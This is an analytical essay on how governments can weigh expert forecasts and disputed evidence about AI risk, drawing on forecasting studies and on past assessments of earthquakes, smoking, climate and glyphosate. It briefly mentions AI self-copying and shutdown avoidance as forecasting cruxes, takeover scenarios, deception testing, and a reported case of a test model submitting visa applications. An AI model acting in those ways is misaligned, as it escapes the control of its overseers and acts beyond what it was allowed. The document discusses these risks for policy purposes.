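Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four results about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Multiplying the four ratios together, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, would therefore overstate the evidence for them.

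The experts may also have done better because they expected faster technical change of every kind. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were again further off. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

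Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. An assessor still has reason to ask any expert who predicts a sudden jump or a plateau why the current trend would not continue.

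Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to participants' views on risks by 2100. Cooke's method would therefore not have settled the dispute, because weighting people by short-term accuracy would not have consistently favoured either high or low estimates of long-term risk. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

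### The adversarial collaboration published in 2024

The institute next tried to find out why people disagreed. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, which is a joint study by people who disagree, under rules that both sides accept beforehand. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical read background material, talked online and by video, and summarised each other's arguments. The table gives median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024.

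| | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
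| Year when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group moved by 5 points, but many participants said the study's arguments had not caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the main issue. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and evaluators are about to test whether AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The expert thinks there is a 50% chance that it can, and would raise their risk estimate to 30% if it could and lower it to 10% if it could not. The sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance, and would move to 0.55% or 0.05%. If the evaluators find nothing, the gap of about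 20 points between the two estimates halves. If they find the ability, the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold, but the expert's rises too, and the gap grows to 29 points. If the two outcomes are weighted by the average of their forecasts for the test, the expected gap is about a fifth smaller than the original one.

The institute expected real cruxes to close much less of the gap than this invented one. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous abilities such as self-copying and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of participants. AI's economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

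The two groups differed mainly about four things:

- how soon AI will be far more capable than humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether even a very advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to many large mammals.

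The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary replied that this might not be just a preference, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points seem right. The worried group needs such arguments because AI is new, but that does not make the arguments more reliable. An assessor can ask for separate evidence for each step.

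The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the figures of 0.12% and 20% do not show what sceptical or worried experts in general believe. The worried participants came through the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI risk, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on that risk and paid for the study. A government would therefore be wrong to quote 20% as "the expert view", but this selection does not undermine the main finding, that informed people who argued for weeks hardly converged.

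Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have also had mixed effects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory held. For an assessor, learning this may be a more realistic aim than getting the two sides to agree.

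### A standing panel of experts

The institute's largest current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts every month or so since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

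In 2025 the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of leading labs, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. For instance, they disagreed about whether AI would by 2040 solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

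Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports a median forecast of 60% for that question and 20% for the same achievement by 2030. The achievement came in November 2026, when mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. One such surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time, but it is in the same direction as the misses in the 2022 tournament.

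Forecasts made in 2026 also became outdated quickly. In the spring, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

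People do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters in a survey about progress during 2025 were mostly close, although they underestimated results on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 points.

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about catastrophes, which it defined as events that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The figures below are median expert estimates of the chance that AI causes one. The estimates for slow and rapid progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

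| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Some of the extra risk in a world with rapid AI progress could come from weaker regulation or more rivalry between countries, which might accompany that progress, so these figures do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five. To learn the effect of a policy, a government would have to ask about that policy directly.

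LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agree, unlike the two groups in the earlier studies. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The apparent conflict between experts and trained forecasters therefore depends partly on which experts the organisers invite. LEAP looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, while the adversarial collaboration looked for people who were worried.

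The Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported a result from its LEAP panel. Panellists had predicted how the panel itself would describe AI progress in 2030, and on average they expected 23% of the panel to say "rapid". The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then revised its report after critics pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who expects 23% of a panel to say "rapid" may be almost certain that the majority will not. An assessor should publish the exact wording of each question beside the result.

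### Other panels, and AI forecasters

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 study that used the Delphi method with 272 experts. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates are much higher than that of LEAP's experts, who gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

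Much of this difference comes from definitions. In the MIT study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, according to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*. LEAP's threshold was hundreds of millions of deaths.

Definitions probably do not explain the whole gap between LEAP's forecasts and the MIT study's. LEAP's answers about smaller disasters imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of a single event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. If the 18 kinds of risk in the MIT study were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the real figure would be lower. The MIT experts could also count gradual losses, such as those from fraud, and they assumed that nobody took further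 action to reduce the risks. Even so, a minister who saw only one of these studies would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

AI models can now make such forecasts themselves. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in another contest that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters did slightly better than a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Alexander (2026) warns in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well AI does on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Governments often need answers to questions of that kind.

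In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four AI models regularly estimate catastrophic risks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the figure from LEAP's experts. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Two of the models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. An assessor should not treat the four estimates as independent, because both companies have a stake in the answer and could influence it through training.

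### Common ground between two opposed forecasts

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change society over decades, much as electricity did. In November, authors from both sides published a joint statement of what they agreed on.

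Both sides accepted that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that researchers do not yet know how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI short of "strong AGI" would behave like a normal technology, but that strong AGI would not if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing. Both favoured more transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to be able to track what labs are doing and notice if AI began improving itself very quickly in secret.

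An assessor can start from the shared points and spend hearings on the rest. But the statement did not attach probabilities to most of its claims, so nobody can score it like a forecast.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have also been unstable. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. By the middle of 2026, their group had moved its dates slightly earlier still (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). Forecasters are right to change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a government that had planned around the most recent forecast would have had to change its plans twice in about a year.

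Large surveys have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), points out that one survey's median date for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. In that survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Some delay between inventing a technology and using it is reasonable, but wording the same question differently can also shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

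### What governments can do with forecasts

Forecasts are most useful to a government when they concern events in the next year or two that someone can check. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The analysis found that the probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were consistently biased in some highly consequential areas. An assessor could ask labs and critics to predict the next model's score on a particular test, then publish how accurate each prediction was.

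Forecasts of catastrophes have no such track record, and waiting will not quickly create one. Suppose one expert gives AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and another gives it 5%. If none happens, the first expert will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second 95%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.05, so the outcome would be very weak evidence about who had been right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and short-term events that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find.

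Past errors about AI weaken claims of expertise on every side. Superforecasters' general record does not prove that they understand AI, since they underestimated its progress more than the experts did, though the experts cannot claim much credit for being less wrong. Faster progress than expected also does not prove that the most worried people are right, because much of the dispute is about what goals very capable AI will have and how society will respond. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that even people who predicted AI's abilities well have done worse at predicting politics, geopolitics and culture, and that these increasingly determine how AI will turn out.

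Sarma and colleagues suggest using long-range forecasts the way military planners use scenarios, which is to prepare for a dangerous contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could also decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. The report also recommends that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Sarma and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write the first draft of the report, which people then checked and revised.

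Intelligence agencies have some experience with forecasting. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored the tournament in which most superforecasters first qualified, by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year. A second RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), argues that agencies should add forecasting to their existing techniques instead of replacing them, and that explicit probabilities and carefully worded questions would complement scenario planning, red teams and other structured methods.

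For example, a red team might describe how criminals could use a new AI model to shut down hospitals. Analysts could then ask how likely a successful attack of that kind is within 12 months, and what share of hospitals will have installed a particular defence by then. Numbers would also make it easier to learn from mistakes. If the event happens, an analyst who thought it 80% likely gets a Brier score of 0.04 and one who thought it 55% likely gets 0.20. If both had only written "likely", as US standards allow, their forecasts couldn't be scored differently.

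These additions seem worth trying because they require few resources and leave a record, although structured techniques also seemed sensible before researchers tested them. An agency could have some teams use forecasting and others not, then compare the teams' accuracy.

As with the bin Laden raid, the same action can be right on every estimate. Many of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought their own estimates were worryingly high. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, a 0.12% chance of one means an expected loss of about 10 million lives. Inexpensive precautions that clearly reduced the danger could therefore be worthwhile on either group's figures. Whether the risk is 0.12% or 20% matters much more for expensive measures, such as halting AI development, which would also delay whatever benefits AI brings.

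## How other disputed risks have been assessed

Governments have often had to judge a risk while companies, campaigners and scientists disagreed about it. The procedure that US nuclear regulators recommend for estimating earthquake risk is the most useful model for AI, because it lets experts argue for their own theories but leaves the conclusion to people who must set advocacy aside. Assessors of smoking, climate change and the weedkiller glyphosate used other rules, with mixed results. All of these risks changed much more slowly than AI does.

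### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute each estimated how often strong earthquake shaking would hit nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Both ranked the plants in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

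A later review by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, attributed the gap between the estimates to how each group had questioned its experts. An observer might have suspected bias instead, because electricity companies stood to gain from low estimates. Livermore found at first that the groups had made different assumptions about how the ground shakes, which small earthquakes to ignore and whether to correct for local ground conditions. This did not explain why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different assumptions. Further work at Livermore traced the difference to the way the experts were questioned, and once the researchers allowed for this, the estimates differed only by small factors.

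The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of seven specialists, then wrote a procedure for using experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Energy Department and the Electric Power Research Institute paid for the work, so the regulator and the industry both had a stake in it. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) contains the full rules. In a summary, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), the committee concluded that conflicting results usually came from differences in procedure, not in science. In earlier studies, experts had often had to defend theories and judge them at the same time, with too little chance to argue face to face.

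The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018, separates these roles.

| Role | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the study and owns the result | Does not intervene in the technical work |
| Resource expert | Presents data, including their flaws | Does not argue for a theory |
| Proponent | Argues for a theory and answers challenges | Has no say in how much weight it gets |
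| Evaluator | Tests the theories and builds the final model | Must judge impartially, even theories of their own |
| Review panel | Checks the procedure and the reasons given | Does not decide whether it agrees with the answer |
| Regulator | Observes, then accepts or rejects the study | Takes no part in the technical discussions |

In a full study, the evaluators hold three workshops. At the first, resource experts present the data. At the second, proponents of rival theories defend them against challenges. The evaluators then combine the theories they find credible into a draft model, giving each a weight, and defend the draft to the review panel at the third workshop. After revising it, they calculate how often to expect shaking of each strength and how uncertain that estimate is. They must explain every choice in their report in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation.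 The reviewers then state in a letter whether the evaluators followed the rules and justified their decisions.

The evaluators must cover the full range of technically defensible interpretations, but they can leave out a theory if they explain why in writing. They may not give a tiny weight to a theory they consider indefensible just to look inclusive. These rules are a good defence against false balance, and they give supporters of an excluded theory written reasons to challenge.

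A proponent can also serve as an evaluator, as long as everyone knows which role the person is playing at the time. According to the NRC, some people who switched roles admitted weaknesses in their own theories and even recommended against using them. This is encouraging, but the account comes from practitioners of the method, such as Kevin Coppersmith, who helped write both the original rules and the 2018 guidance. Conflicts of interest do not automatically disqualify anyone, though the NRC recommends recording them. The leader of an evaluation team must deal with members who are repeatedly biased, and remove them if they will not change.

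The guidance also warns about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already seen. It suggests showing evaluators early results only in relative terms, so that they can see which assumptions matter most without learning whether the plant's design would be strong enough. People assessing an AI model could similarly agree on how to interpret its tests before finding out whether the result would block its release.

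Extreme opinions had caused trouble in earlier studies. One expert had been certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. If the other four members of a five-person panel each gave this a probability of 0.1%, weighting everyone equally would produce an average of about 20%. If the panel agreed that only one specialist in a hundred would share the extreme view, and gave it a weight of 1%, the average would be about 1.1%. An assessor could abuse this adjustment to silence an inconvenient critic, so Budnitz and colleagues reserved the word "outlier" for experts who hold an extreme view and cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid.

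The committee asked experts to agree on how to describe the range of views among informed specialists. It had found this much easier than getting them to agree about the science, which it did not expect. This is a realistic aim for AI too, given how little the two sides changed their views in the adversarial collaboration. The National Research Council liked the separate roles but was not sure that experts could assess what their whole field thought. Under the 2018 guidance, evaluators instead decide which interpretations they can defend, so they rely less on guesses about colleagues and more on their own judgement.

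Nobody has shown that the procedure makes estimates more accurate. The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can prove that evaluators have captured the right range. The gap between the 1980s studies narrowed, which is good evidence that the way researchers question experts affects the estimates, but two studies can reach similar results and both be wrong. Plant operators across the United States used the procedure to reassess their sites after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and other countries have adopted it, but this adoption mainly shows that regulators find the results easier to trust.

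An assessor of AI could treat a lab's engineers as resource experts when they present test results and as proponents when they argue that a model is safe. Critics could fill both roles too, but neither side would write the conclusion. The sponsor should be the government. For a nuclear plant, the sponsor is usually the company seeking the regulator's approval, and it appoints the project manager, who signs the contracts with everyone else. An AI lab with that power could favour evaluators it expected to be lenient.

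Seismologists also share most of their data, so a review panel can often tell if the evaluators have missed something important, but reviewers of an AI assessment might never learn that a lab had run a relevant test. Earthquake faults change slowly, too, while a lab may replace its model before a full study ends. The NRC allows lighter studies. In the simplest kind, about two evaluators and two reviewers work mainly from existing research. Recent NRC slides suggest this could sometimes be enough for one part of the analysis at lower-risk plants. An assessor of AI could run a light study of each new model and save the full procedure for questions that remain relevant from one model to the next, such as how reliably tests detect deception.

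### The 1964 committee on smoking

In June 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, announced that a committee would review the research on smoking and health. He invited medical organisations, two federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, to nominate members, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Officials then circulated lists of candidates, and each side could strike out any name for any reason, as a participant recalled in an oral history for the LBJ Presidential Library (1990).

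Two representatives of the tobacco industry also helped write the original criteria. Donald Shopland, who worked for the committee, told the Cancer History Project that the organisers wanted nobody who had taken a stand on the issue. In practice, this ruled out almost everyone who had done research on it. The rule also applied to staff. Tobacco lawyers forced Herman Kraybill, the executive director, to resign after he told a journalist that the evidence "definitely suggests" smoking was dangerous, according to the online encyclopedia article *Smoking and Health*, and nobody replaced him.

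The ten members did no experiments of their own. They reviewed existing studies, including several that had together followed more than a million men. Because researchers could not ethically order people to smoke, the committee needed a way to decide when a statistical link was evidence of a cause. AJMC lists its five criteria:

- whether different studies found the same link
- how strong the link was
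- how specific it was to a particular disease
- whether smoking came before the disease
- whether the link fitted what scientists already knew

The members wrote that this was ultimately a matter of judgement, which no statistical test could replace. They stated their criteria, which at least let readers see how they had reached that judgement.

On January 11, 1964, after 14 months of work, Terry went on television to present the committee's 387-page report, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It concluded that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men, and no member published a dissent. Tobacco companies found it hard to call the committee biased because they had been able to reject any of its members. The conclusion was also more convincing because the members had not been committed to it beforehand.

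The members were neutral, but they still wrongly described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, a judgement that the Surgeon General's office reversed in 1988. They were right about lung cancer largely because the published evidence was already strong and because capable scientists could learn it in about a year.

An assessor of AI would lose much more expertise by excluding everyone who has taken a public position. Many of the people who understand the newest models work for labs, have left them in protest or have signed public statements about AI. Newcomers could not catch up by reading published research, because much of the best evidence is private and the rest goes out of date quickly. The rule would also admit people who have opinions but have kept them quiet. The organisers could have avoided some of these problems by letting partisans testify and barring them only from writing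 the conclusion, as the earthquake procedure does.

Striking names is also harder when a dispute has more than two sides. If each party independently rejected 40% of the candidates, two parties would leave 36% of the list, but five would leave only about 8%. Giving each party a small, fixed number of strikes would let it remove the people it distrusted most without letting it reject the whole list.

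### The 2025 climate working group

Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, chose a panel very differently in 2025. He picked five scientists to write about the effects of greenhouse gases shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment (Los Angeles Times, 2026). E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* describes the five as handpicked climate sceptics. The government said the panel, called the Climate Working Group, would "provide clarity and balance".

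In July the group published a report arguing that the effects of greenhouse gases on the US climate were probably less severe than many scientists believed. Lee Zeldin, who runs the Environmental Protection Agency, cited the report to justify a plan to repeal the "endangerment finding", according to a news story that the International District Energy Association (2026) reposted. The agency's 2009 finding is the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases.

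Within weeks, Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised more than 85 outside scientists to write a rebuttal of over 400 pages, in which they accused the group of citing research selectively and misrepresenting it. The same month, September 2025, the National Academies published their own review of the evidence and concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the case for it had since become stronger. Climate scientists have reputations and research funding to protect, but anyone could check their objections against published data.

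Two nonprofits, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had already sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act requires committees that advise the government to hold public meetings and include balanced viewpoints, as S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) explains. The department argued that its group was exempt. On September 17, Judge William Young ruled that the Act applied to the group but denied a preliminary injunction because the nonprofits had not shown irreparable harm, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025).

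The government later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law. Young ruled that the department had failed to hold open meetings, keep open records and maintain a fair balance of views, according to Energy Central's *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*. He ordered it to release the group's records and, in January 2026, the names of the federal employees who had reviewed the report. In his final judgment on January 30, he declared that the group had not been exempt from the Act but accepted that the disclosures had made up for the earlier secrecy, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He dismissed the case against the Environmental Protection Agency because he saw no persuasive evidence that it had broken the Act.

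The court ruled only on the procedure, not the climate science, and its remedy came six months after the report. By then Zeldin had used the report and the department had disbanded the group. The lawsuit did expose the group's internal messages, which may make other officials more careful.

Wright could reasonably have asked sceptics to look for errors in earlier climate assessments. But he could also have let the people who wrote those assessments reply in the same volume, much as the two teams answered each other in 1976.

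A one-sided report on AI would be much harder to correct than one on climate change. The climate scientists could respond quickly because they had decades of shared measurements and earlier reviews. If a government panel declared that a lab's unreleased model was harmless, or that it was about to escape human control, outside scientists might have no data to check the claim. The lab might be the only party able to reply, and many readers would distrust its answer. Rules about who sits on a panel, and who may respond to its report before publication, are more important for AI than for climate change.

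The 1972 Act would provide only some of that protection. It covers the president's council of science advisers, for example, but not committees made up entirely of federal employees or those set up by the CIA or the Director of National Intelligence. It also allows closed meetings about trade secrets and classified information, which an AI panel would often need to discuss. Even then, the government could publish the panel's members and their interests, the exact question they were asked, and a list of the evidence they saw.

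### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Assessors can follow their rules in good faith and still contradict each other. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer.

| | IARC | EFSA |
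|---|---|---|
| People who judged | Invited scientists | Experts from EU member states |
| Subject | Glyphosate and products containing it | Glyphosate alone |
| Evidence | Publicly available studies | Public studies and unpublished company studies |
| Approach | One positive study could outweigh several negative ones | All the evidence weighed together |

This account of the two approaches comes from a 2015 Lincoln Daily News story, which also notes that IARC identifies hazards while EFSA assesses risks. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, and the risk depends on how much of it people encounter. Similarly, what an AI model can do is different from how likely it is to cause harm in ordinary use. But the distinction between hazard and risk cannot explain the whole disagreement, because EFSA also concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard.

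IARC and EFSA also interpreted some of the same animal studies differently. EFSA (2015) explained that IARC saw significant effects in two rat studies and rising trends in two mouse studies, while European reviewers found the mouse results insignificant. EFSA also doubted evidence from tumours that appeared only at high doses, because the animals might have had general poisoning.

The choice of statistical test alone can reverse a conclusion. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice a zero, low, medium or high dose of a chemical. Four mice in the high-dose group develop a rare tumour, and no others do. If the researchers compare only that group with the untreated mice, chance alone would put all four tumours in the high-dose group about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. If they include all 200 mice, chance would do so only about 0.4% of the time,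 which is well below the threshold.

Neither test is right for every case. Looking at all the groups uses more of the data, but researchers who check 20 unrelated kinds of tumour have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if the chemical is harmless. The same problem arises when a lab or a critic runs many tests on an AI model and reports the most striking result. An assessor can reduce it by asking how many tests they ran and by choosing how to analyse the results before seeing them.

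All but one of the member-state experts in the European review agreed that neither the human nor the animal data showed that glyphosate caused cancer, according to the Irish Examiner's *Variance in expert views on whether the herbicide glyphosate is carcinogenic*. Reporting the lone dissent was better than hiding it, but readers could not tell from a count alone whether the dissenter had a good argument.

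The unpublished studies caused the most distrust. EFSA had five rodent studies that IARC had not used, and campaigners suspected that studies backed by the manufacturer, Monsanto, had influenced EFSA. According to Alberta Farmer Express' *Scientists take sides*, an EFSA spokesman replied that a study's funding was irrelevant if the study was well designed, conducted and reported. EFSA (2017), replying to an open letter about glyphosate, described how it checks for poor design, departures from the study plan and the effects of chance.

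Because these checks look for faults in the studies that companies submit, they cannot reveal any that companies withhold. IARC considers only public evidence, so companies can keep a study out of its review by not publishing it, and the missing results may be reassuring as well as alarming. Since 2021, EU law has partly addressed this problem by requiring companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application. AI labs could register their tests in the same way.

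Two state institutes could reach opposite conclusions about an AI model because they tested different things, so a minister should not assume that one was biased or incompetent. One might have tested the bare model with expert users, while the other tested the finished product with its safeguards switched on. IARC is willing to let one positive result outweigh several negative ones. That approach would be suitable for testing a claim that nobody can get past the safeguards, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users will get past them.

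The dispute about glyphosate has lasted more than a decade. EFSA reviewed the chemical again in 2023, drawing on an assessment report of about 11,000 pages. In June 2025 the European Commission asked for a review of new cancer data from the Global Glyphosate Study, and in March 2026 EFSA published the minutes of a meeting with the institute behind the study. This later work is still useful because glyphosate is the same molecule it was in 2015. An AI lab may replace a model before two institutes have worked out why they disagree about it, so the institutes would need to compare their questions and methods before they started testing.

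## How governments and international panels take evidence on AI risk in 2026

In 2026, a government can get advice about AI risk from state testing bodies, panels of advisers or international groups of scientists. These bodies differ in who sits on them, who supplies their evidence, who can check it, how they record dissent and what they publish. Those that see labs' private evidence tend to publish little of it, and the fullest reports come from bodies that work mainly from evidence that is already public.

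### The US Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

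Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It therefore cannot order a lab to hand over evidence, but some of its members run agencies that can. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can require companies to answer written questions.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover the security of computers and vital infrastructure, biosecurity and other fields with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The members did not discuss new laws or rules,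 according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

Some members of the task force have potential conflicts of interest. Michael's department buys AI and has been fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". He is also building the system labs will use to report breaches, hacks and other failures to the government, so Anthropic may have to report its mistakes to an official whose department it is fighting in court. Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helped set up a political group opposed to mandatory safety testing. Readers of the officials' conclusions should know about these interests, though they don't prove that either official will judge unfairly.

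The task force's leaders have warned labs that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A threat like this can make labs report incidents sooner, but it can also discourage them from looking for incidents they would have to report. US aviation regulators reduce that problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The task force could do the same without weakening its warning, which is aimed at labs that delay or make excuses.

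Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. These groups could provide evidence that labs lack, such as how a hospital would cope with an attack on its computers. But a public-interest group that has seen no test results cannot judge a lab's account of an unreleased model. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing such groups into regulation and giving them all the information the regulator had, but Trump did not promise that much access.

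US intelligence agencies must describe their sources' motives and consider alternative explanations, but these standards do not automatically bind a White House task force, even one led by the director of national intelligence. Clayton could ask his colleagues to follow them anyway.

### The president's science council

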